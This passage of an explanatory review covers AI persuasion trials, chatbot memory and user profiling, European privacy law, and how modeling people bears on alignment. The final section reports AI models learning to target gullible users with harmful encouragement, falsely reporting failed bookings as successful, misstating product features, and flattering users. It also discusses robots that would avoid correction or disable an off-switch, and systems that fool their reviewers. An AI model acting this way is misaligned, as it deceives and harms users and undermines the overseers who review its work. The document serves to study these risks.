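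These trials normally use facts that participants have reported about themselves. A deployed chatbot would often have to guess such facts, and it can guess wrong. Trials of persuasion based on inferred attributes seem to be rare, and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, describe the effects of such inferences as an important gap in research.

### Debates with GPT-4

In the best-known trial, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes, on a side assigned at random. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

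The researchers reported changes in the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The last row of the table isolates the effect of personalization.

| Opponent | Compared with | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | Person without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | Person without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
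| Person with personal data | Person without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

It is easy to misread the 81% as meaning that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A participant with a 50% chance of ending above some level of agreement has odds of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Raising the odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812, and converting back gives

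*p* = 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

An 81% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to about 64%, whereas an 81% increase in the chance itself would raise it to about 91%. The same change in odds raises a 20% chance to only 31%. Salvi and colleagues describe their result in a similar way, reporting that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

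That figure also combines the effects of two changes, replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data. In the table, these effects are 1.219 and 1.487, which multiply to about 1.81. The effect of the data alone would raise a 50% chance to about 60%, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 69%, so the trial is compatible with either a large benefit from personalization or none.

The original paper reported this comparison as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying that this value came from a calculation error and that the correct one is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Summaries written before the correction may still cite the trial as proof that it did.

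It is also unclear how GPT-4 might have used the data. Its writing style was almost the same with and without the data, and the researchers suspect that it raised different issues. The debate format is also unusual. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, so an opponent also had to keep them from persuading themselves.

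### Demographics and personality in written messages

Earlier trials used written messages instead of debates, and their results conflicted. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompts. The resulting messages were persuasive, but no more so than untargeted ones, however many attributes the model received. They suggest that the best case for a policy may be much the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 may have modeled particular groups' beliefs inaccurately.

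Sandra Matz and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in the same year. They had ChatGPT fit messages about consumer products, health advice and political appeals to people's psychological profiles, including personality traits. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people judged the fitted messages significantly more persuasive, and the messages had significantly more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. This doesn't directly contradict the null result on political attitudes, because people can judge a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit personality traits. The fitted versions were slightly more persuasive than generic ones, according to Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*.

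Matz and Jacob Teeny also warned against treating the null result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they thought later experiments might find an advantage.

### Personalization compared with other changes

A much larger set of experiments found that fitting messages to the person made them slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, who rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

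The team tried three ways of personalizing the conversation. The simplest added the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned models on successful earlier conversations, about half of which came with information about the participant, including their age, education, ideology and trust in AI. The third used a separate model, called a reward model, to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model was trained to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, and its personalized version also used the same information about the participant.

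Across all three methods, personalization added an average of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. It never added more than one point. The table compares this with other changes the team tested.

| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
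| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for less than a twentieth of it. How personalization compares with training depends on the training method. A reward model improved the persuasiveness of commercial models only slightly more than personalization did, and fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations had no clear effect. The two versions of GPT-4o probably differed in many ways, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which differences mattered.

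The effective changes all led models to make more factual claims. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among the experimental conditions. But telling the later GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate from 78% to 62%. In political conversations like these, large numbers of doubtful claims seem to be a bigger danger than messages fitted to the listener.

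### Beating expert persuaders without personal data

Later work supports the importance of volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. AI changed attitudes by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and raised more money than they did when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

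The main experiments never gave the AI information about the listener, so they don't measure personalization, but they show that AI can outperform experts even without it. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, and the models averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

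This is strong evidence that volume or speed matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of tailoring within the conversation. A shorter message also leaves less room to respond to what the other person has said, and participants felt less understood by the limited AI. However, their ratings of its arguments fell almost twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood, which better fits the explanation based on information.

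Two other findings suggest that experts gained little by focusing on the listener. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants the team examined. One general approach evidently works on many kinds of people, although each group might respond better to arguments chosen for it.

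In the persuasion games described earlier, o3 also persuaded real people better than human persuaders did, even though it had trouble finding out what a target knew and wanted.

### Five days of personal advice

All of these trials measured the effect of a message, a debate or a short conversation. Personalization might matter more over time, as a chatbot learns about someone and the person comes to trust it. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested repeated use with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a description based on a long survey about the person's life and personality. For a third, it started afresh each day.

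People in the first two groups noticed the personalization, but it changed little. Whichever version they had, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed. In a final task, personalization made no detectable difference to how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions people accepted. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted more of its plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

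On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than those in the third group, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. They acknowledge that the instructions on how to personalize, which the chatbots in both groups received, may have caused it. In any trial that tells only one group's model to personalize, including the debates with GPT-4, the instructions themselves may likewise affect the result.

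In the survey group, the difference in willingness to take advice narrowed over the five days. The trial did not test whether a personalized chatbot could move people toward a particular opinion. The researchers told the models to use only what participants had stated and not to speculate.

### Why the results differ

Different baselines explain some of the apparent conflict. The 81% increase in odds comes from comparing GPT-4 with people, while the 0.43 points come from comparing AI with AI. When the debate trial compared AI with AI, it had only 150 debates in each condition, so its estimate could easily be too high by chance.

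Message length may also affect how much it helps to fit an argument to the listener. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. With so little space, choosing an argument that suits the listener could make the message noticeably more persuasive. A model that writes 300 words per reply can include several arguments, one of which may suit the listener anyway. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both length and personal information in the same trial.

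Dialogue could also make advance information less useful, since the model can ask people what they think. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from it in written messages either, where the model could not ask. Poor data does not fully explain the small effects, because the 2025 experiments gave models people's own reasons for their views, which should be more useful than their age or gender.

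The subject of the message may matter more. An advertiser can mention a phone's camera to one person and its price to another, and both may buy it for different reasons. But the strongest arguments about a tax may be the same for nearly everyone. If so, the positive results of Matz and colleagues could hold for shopping, while the small effects hold for politics.

### Lasting change and real use

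Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

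These figures describe AI persuasion as a whole. If the 0.43 points added by personal information faded at the same rate as the rest of the effect, about 0.06 would remain after several months, which is too little for a follow-up of this size to detect.

Personalization could be weaker or stronger in ordinary use than in the trials. The participants were paid, and in the 2026 study their conversations with AI about politics lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than many people would spend arguing with a chatbot about policy. But someone may consult the same chatbot hundreds of times, tell it far more than people report in any survey, and want its advice. The five-day trial is a step toward studying such use, but it was short and the conversation topics were assigned.

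The effect of wrong guesses is also unknown. A model that mistakes a teenager for a parent may choose an argument that suits the user less well than a generic one. To measure this, a trial could give the same model a person's true attributes, its own guesses about that person, or a stranger's attributes, with the same instruction to use them. If the guesses worked no better than the stranger's attributes, any gain over a generic message would come from the instruction to personalize.

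## Stored profiles, and what users can see and change

In the persuasion trials, researchers chose which facts a model received about each person. Commercial chatbots collect such facts themselves and store them in a profile, part of which users can read and edit. The user model also affects the answers, but no setting lets users see it.

### How a note reaches a later conversation

ChatGPT's original memory feature could turn a passing remark into a lasting note:

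1. Someone asks for a quick dinner recipe and mentions being vegetarian.
2. The model calls a memory tool and writes a note such as "User is vegetarian".
3. The product stores the note with the person's account.
4. Weeks later, the person asks for restaurants in Lisbon. The product adds the note to the text that the model processes along with the question.
5. The model recommends vegetarian restaurants.

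The person never asked for a note in step 2. To find out how often ChatGPT saves notes without being asked, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. They used their legal right to get a copy of their data and donated their chat histories. Of the 80 histories, 65 contained notes, with 2,050 notes in total.

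| Reported result | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| 96% of notes created without a request | Notes whose triggering message had no phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory" |
| 28% contain personal data | Notes that GPT-4o labeled as personal data, given the legal definition |
| 52% contain psychological information | Notes that GPT-4o assigned to at least one of seven kinds of mental state |
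| 84% grounded in what the user said | The average share of a note's words that also appear in the current conversation or in ChatGPT's earlier notes |

The 96% may be somewhat too high. The researchers list only English phrases, but 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages, so the search could have missed a request in Italian or German. Even so, users clearly hadn't requested most of the notes.

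Some of the psychological notes were trivial, while others were intimate, such as one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Of all the psychological notes, 73% contained a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences, so many of them may reveal little about a person's inner life.

Health information is more troubling, because OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details unless the user asked. About 7% of the notes, or roughly 144, contained information in the legally sensitive categories, most often about health. The researchers found only 84 requests to save anything, so even if every request had concerned something sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive notes without being asked. This estimate depends on GPT-4o's labels, which matched human labels 74% of the time.

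### When a note goes beyond what someone said

The 84% is a poor measure of whether the notes were faithful. A note can share most of its words with a message and still misstate it. Counting earlier notes as support is also circular, since a mistaken note can make a later one look well founded. When the researchers compared notes only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%.

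They also had GPT-4o judge whether each note followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. By this measure, nearly a quarter of the notes went beyond the user's words. In one case, a request for bands like Nirvana produced the note "User likes Nirvana." The note is probably true, but the user might have been asking for a friend's party. Some of the "unsupported" notes may have been based on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

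These figures describe an older version of memory. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 system wrote notes during a conversation. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats, and a more capable version of it now maintains the whole memory. The technology news site Thurrott reported this version's launch in June 2026, along with a summary that users can review. OpenAI designed the new system partly to fix outdated notes, such as one that still places a traveler in Singapore after the trip. But because the system combines information from many chats, often no single message triggers an entry, which would make a study like this one harder to repeat.

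### Showing people what their chats reveal

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 18 ChatGPT users in the United States looked at inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers' tool first extracted facts from the messages, then drew conclusions that the messages did not state. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave email might suggest that the writer feels pressure to work while ill. Each person rated about 12 inferences. They picked half themselves, and the tool chose the rest for their sensitivity.

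People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended heavily on whether an inference was surprising as well as intrusive:

| How the person rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
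| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

People were not always comfortable with accurate inferences. They rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. Some accurate inferences touched on gender identity or unpublished research. Other inferences were wrong because the tool had misread why someone wrote a message. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated details from it as facts about that participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit.

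Participants also cared who would use an inference. Their average comfort was 3.75 when the chatbot's provider would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act for them. The questions changed the recipient and the purpose together, so the study can't show which mattered more.

The sample was small and familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from those ChatGPT makes. The ratings are still useful evidence of how people react to this kind of inference.

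### A live display of the user model

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that came closer to showing people the user model itself. It used the probes described earlier to display the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that Llama-2-Chat appeared to infer, and updated them as the conversation went on. People could also set an attribute, which steered the model toward it, and then generate a new answer.

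Nineteen people tried the display while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Sixteen were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. After six turns, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. It was less accurate for women than for men (59% against 70%, averaged over all turns).

Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or that the model was so accurate. Five found it uncomfortable to see, but participants generally wanted to see it. One said she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

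Ten people linked their trust to the display's accuracy, and some trusted the chatbot more when it was right about them. Others lost trust after they changed the settings and saw how the answers changed. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male. Another participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. The display may still be useful when it lowers people's trust in a biased chatbot.

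As with other steering experiments, these discoveries don't show how the chatbot treats real users with those attributes, and Garg's doubts about the probes apply here too. But even when the display is wrong about a user, it can help explain the chatbot's behavior. For example, it showed one man as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

### What ChatGPT users can change

ChatGPT has no such dashboard, but it does have controls for its stored profile. Claude and Gemini also have memory features, though their controls may differ. The table compares what participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted with the closest options described in OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

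| What people wanted | Closest option in ChatGPT | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| See the evidence for an inference | A list of sources under some answers | It may leave out some of what shaped the answer |
| Correct a mistake | Edit the memory summary or a saved note | The summary does not include everything ChatGPT can draw on |
| Keep a fact but limit its use | "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT should mention it less, but the original source remains |
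| Have information expire after a task | A temporary chat, which creates no memories | The user has to choose it before the conversation starts |

Removing a fact completely can take several steps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note made from it, and deleting the note doesn't delete the chat. The same fact may also be in an uploaded file or a connected email account. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

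Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer may be incomplete. In the audits described earlier, models rarely named the group they had inferred when users asked, even when that inference had affected their answers.

### Age prediction and advertising

ChatGPT openly acts on an inference about one attribute, the user's age. In January 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported the launch of a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use the product and the age of the account. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at signup. If the system predicts that a user is a minor, ChatGPT limits some content, including romantic roleplay and graphic violence.

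People can see whether ChatGPT treats them as under or over 18, but they can't change it. An adult misclassified as a minor may have to send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI doesn't receive the images, and Persona deletes them within seven days. Still, the person has to disclose more personal information to correct a guess they didn't ask for. When the system is unsure, OpenAI defaults to the version for minors, which protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

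Stored profiles can also be used for advertising, which participants in the acceptability study liked much less. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and had expanded to the United Kingdom, Brazil, Japan and other countries by August. Only adults on the free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan, see them. If personalization is on, ChatGPT can use past chats and memories to choose an ad. If it is off, users still see ads, but ChatGPT chooses them using only the current conversation and basic details such as general location.

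OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* also claims that advertisers never receive chats or memories, and that ads don't affect answers or appear near topics such as health or politics. Personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that people will have to opt in before ads become personalized, but it doesn't name a region. Whether personalization is on by default may therefore depend on where someone lives.

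Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that a personalized agent's choices can reveal what is in its user's profile, even to outsiders who can't see the profile itself.

### What European law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes information that others infer about the person as well as information the person states. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even an examiner's comments on a test are the candidate's personal data. By that standard, nearly every note about a ChatGPT user is personal data. The study's figure was only 28%, but it seems to have counted mainly names and other identifying details.

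The law treats automated predictions about someone's health, interests or finances as profiling. People can object to profiling in some circumstances, and they can always object when it is used for direct marketing. They also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a loan would have such an effect, but explaining a disease in simpler words almost certainly would not.

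Dash and colleagues' participants used the right of access, which covers inferred data that a company stores. This right is of little help with a chatbot's user model, because the model is held in activations computed during a conversation, and the company normally has no reason to keep them. It is unclear whether activations count as personal data while they exist.

Stricter rules apply to information that reveals someone's health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies may not process it without a specific justification, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice applied these rules to information that reveals such a fact only indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of a person's partner, from which readers could infer the person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the rules apply even if the revealed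 information is incorrect, so they cover a chatbot's record that a user is depressed even when the user isn't. Applied literally, this reasoning could cover a large share of ordinary conversations. For example, a request for halal restaurants may indicate the user's religion.

The EU's AI Act restricts what companies do with inferences about users. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that materially distort people's behavior, either through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, but the distortion doesn't have to be intended.

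Ordinary tailoring will rarely meet this standard, but a chatbot might meet it if it learned of a user's debts and used them to push a ruinous loan. A chatbot can also infer loneliness or grief, but the second ban doesn't list either, so a case based on them might have to rely on the first ban.

### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

Consent is weak protection if people don't know what they are agreeing to, though companies often justify personalization by pointing out that users agreed to it and can turn it off. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to predict what a model could infer from their text. In their own study, 15 of the 18 participants were troubled by how the system could have reached a conclusion. One woman knew what she had typed but was startled by the inference that she might be socially isolated.

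Asking about each inference separately would be more informative, but a system would have to infer that someone is isolated before asking whether it may do so, and the question itself may hurt. A participant who saw an inference about her perseverance through caregiving and coursework said it brought back memories of those struggles. Frequent requests would also wear people down until they approved everything.

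Some inferences are about people who had no say in them. The tool sometimes drew conclusions about a participant from messages someone else had written on a shared account. In ordinary use, someone who asks for advice about a brother's drinking reveals the brother's problem, but only the person asking can change the settings.

Turning off memory doesn't stop a model from inferring facts about the user from the current conversation either, and sometimes the user needs it to. If a woman deletes a note that she is pregnant, then asks which cheeses are safe to eat in the second trimester, the model has to infer the pregnancy again to give a safe answer.

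Dash and colleagues propose rewriting messages before they reach the chatbot. Their system turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 messages, human raters found nearly all the rewritten versions more private and judged that about nine in ten were still useful. But the subject of the question is still a clue about the user, as it was with the question about hook turns.

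Limits on use avoid some of these problems because they don't require people to predict every inference. A company could let a model consider a user's pregnancy when answering the question about cheese, but bar it from saving that fact or using it to choose ads. This would suit participants who accepted an inference in one setting and rejected it in another. Outsiders would have to check that the company followed its own rule, since a user who sees an ad for prams can't tell whether it came from the current conversation, a stored profile or chance.

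## Whether better models of people make AI easier or harder to align

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values. A system with a good model of people can infer more accurately what they want, but it can also work out more easily how to please or mislead them. Much of the debate about which effect will matter more is theoretical, though a few training experiments offer some evidence.

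### What an instruction leaves out

Following an instruction usually requires some idea of what the person meant. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". She might want to find an adviser, fill in the form herself or learn how taxes work. A wrong guess matters more when the system can act for her. Street imagines a system that mistakes a complaint about a boss for a request to send a resignation email.

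Taking a goal literally can be just as bad. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt.

They propose a different setup, now often called an assistance game. A person and a robot are both rewarded according to what the person values, but only she knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what she does. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should help her get some rather than copy her desire and want coffee itself.

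In one of their examples, the pair make office supplies. The value of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is

value = *θ* · *p* + (1 − *θ*) · *q*

where *θ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly she prefers paperclips. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she prefers paperclips only slightly.

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot infers and makes | Value of the robot's items |
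|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | She prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 | 46.8 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She has no strong preference, so it makes 50 of each | 50.0 |

If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. With the robot watching, she does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 to show it that she wants both. Even a robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone will then make 50 of each, because someone working alone would make one of each only if she valued them equally. But a robot that expects her to teach may learn what she wants more quickly.

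In the 2018 paper *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people worked with two kinds of robot on a task that involved choosing ingredients for a recipe. They did better with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that assumed they were acting as if alone. Many said they had behaved similarly with both, which suggests that the improvement came from the robot's model of them.

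### When a system should defer

A system that has inferred what someone wants still has to decide whether to check with them before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this choice. A robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let a person allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot gives an action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. The person knows which it is.

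acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

asking someone who never errs = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is better because she blocks the action whenever it would hurt her. But if she gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

asking = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, so the robot's decision depends on its estimate of her error rate. If that estimate is 0.5, the robot will go ahead without asking, even if she never makes mistakes.

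The 0.4 threshold is also the probability that the action is bad. In general, with these payoffs, a robot that favors acting should ask only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than the robot would be.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
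| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A better model of what people want makes a robot right more often, but also gives it less reason to accept correction. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is overconfidence. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and not acting 0. If the robot is 95% confident that its action is right, but the true probability is 60%, it will overrule a person who errs 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 2 on average, while asking her would be worth 5.

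A robot with no idea what she wants can't choose a useful action to propose, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the game, her decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, such as years of her messages, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

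Developers don't train chatbots to make this calculation, so the game describes an incentive and can't predict what a particular chatbot will do. Its assumptions are still relevant because chatbots already act on guesses about people. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on what it infers about the user's intent.

### How knowing the reviewer weakens the review

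Kumar and Garrabrant make the opposite case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge results, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. A system that models people is likely to learn about those procedures, and can then satisfy them without giving people what they want.

Their example is an AI system that designs a city's public transport and presents sensible-looking plans with persuasive arguments. If the system has learned a lot about transport but little about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it can also predict what convinces reviewers, their approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

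Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved plan is good is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose the system learns to make bad plans look better, so that reviewers approve 60% of those. The probability falls to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The reviewers can no longer rely on their own approval, even though they are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student studying old exam papers instead of the subject.

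They also worry that a small design error could lead such a system to manipulate people, since the ability to predict how people respond and what they overlook is most of what manipulation requires.

They admit that avoiding human models is difficult. Designing a transport system requires some knowledge of the people who will use it, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. Close human supervision would also teach an AI system about its supervisors, so keeping it ignorant of people might mean giving up a useful safeguard.

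Street sees both benefits and risks in the same ability. A model that predicts how a voter will react to an answer could explain the candidates' policies in terms she understands, or could avoid challenging a bias that keeps her from choosing the candidate who would help her community most. Street also cites research in which children who led bullying had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims or the children who defended the victims. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) also lists invasion of privacy and groups of AI systems becoming misaligned together as risks.

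Neither argument shows how large the danger is. In the persuasion trials, giving a model personal information about its listener added little to its influence, so knowing an individual well may help less with manipulation than these arguments suggest. However, the models in those trials were following instructions to persuade, and the trials didn't test what models learn to do when training rewards them for pleasing people.

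### What models learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in most of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to make the approved answers more likely, and repeated the cycle.

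In one scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved only when the chatbot encouraged them to act on their urges. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still advising the others properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

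The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a scenario about booking travel it also changed the form of the problem. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With it, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking.

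Standard tests would have missed much of this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity tests as before training. When a similar model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

The experiment used only simulated users, who may be easier to read than real people. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

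OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. As far as anyone knows, it did not target particular users. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

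OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update, and none of them tested for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

This is weaker evidence about user models than the simulation, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI reported that stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A model can also flatter everyone without knowing anything about them.

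Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the gap between approval and benefit directly. They trained small Llama models to advise simulated shoppers, who rated the advice either before or after learning how their purchase had turned out. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's needs scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored

benefit = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

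so paying $800 when a suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75.

When shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the benefit fell until, on average, they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the model falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer had asked for. When shoppers rated the advice after seeing a simulated outcome, both satisfaction and benefit rose, and the model stated that none of the televisions was 8K.

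### Whether the aim decides

One reply to these worries is that understanding people is a neutral ability. A doctor and a swindler may both notice that someone is frightened, and whether this helps or harms the person depends on how they use the knowledge. On this view, developers should focus on a system's goals and let it understand people as well as it can.

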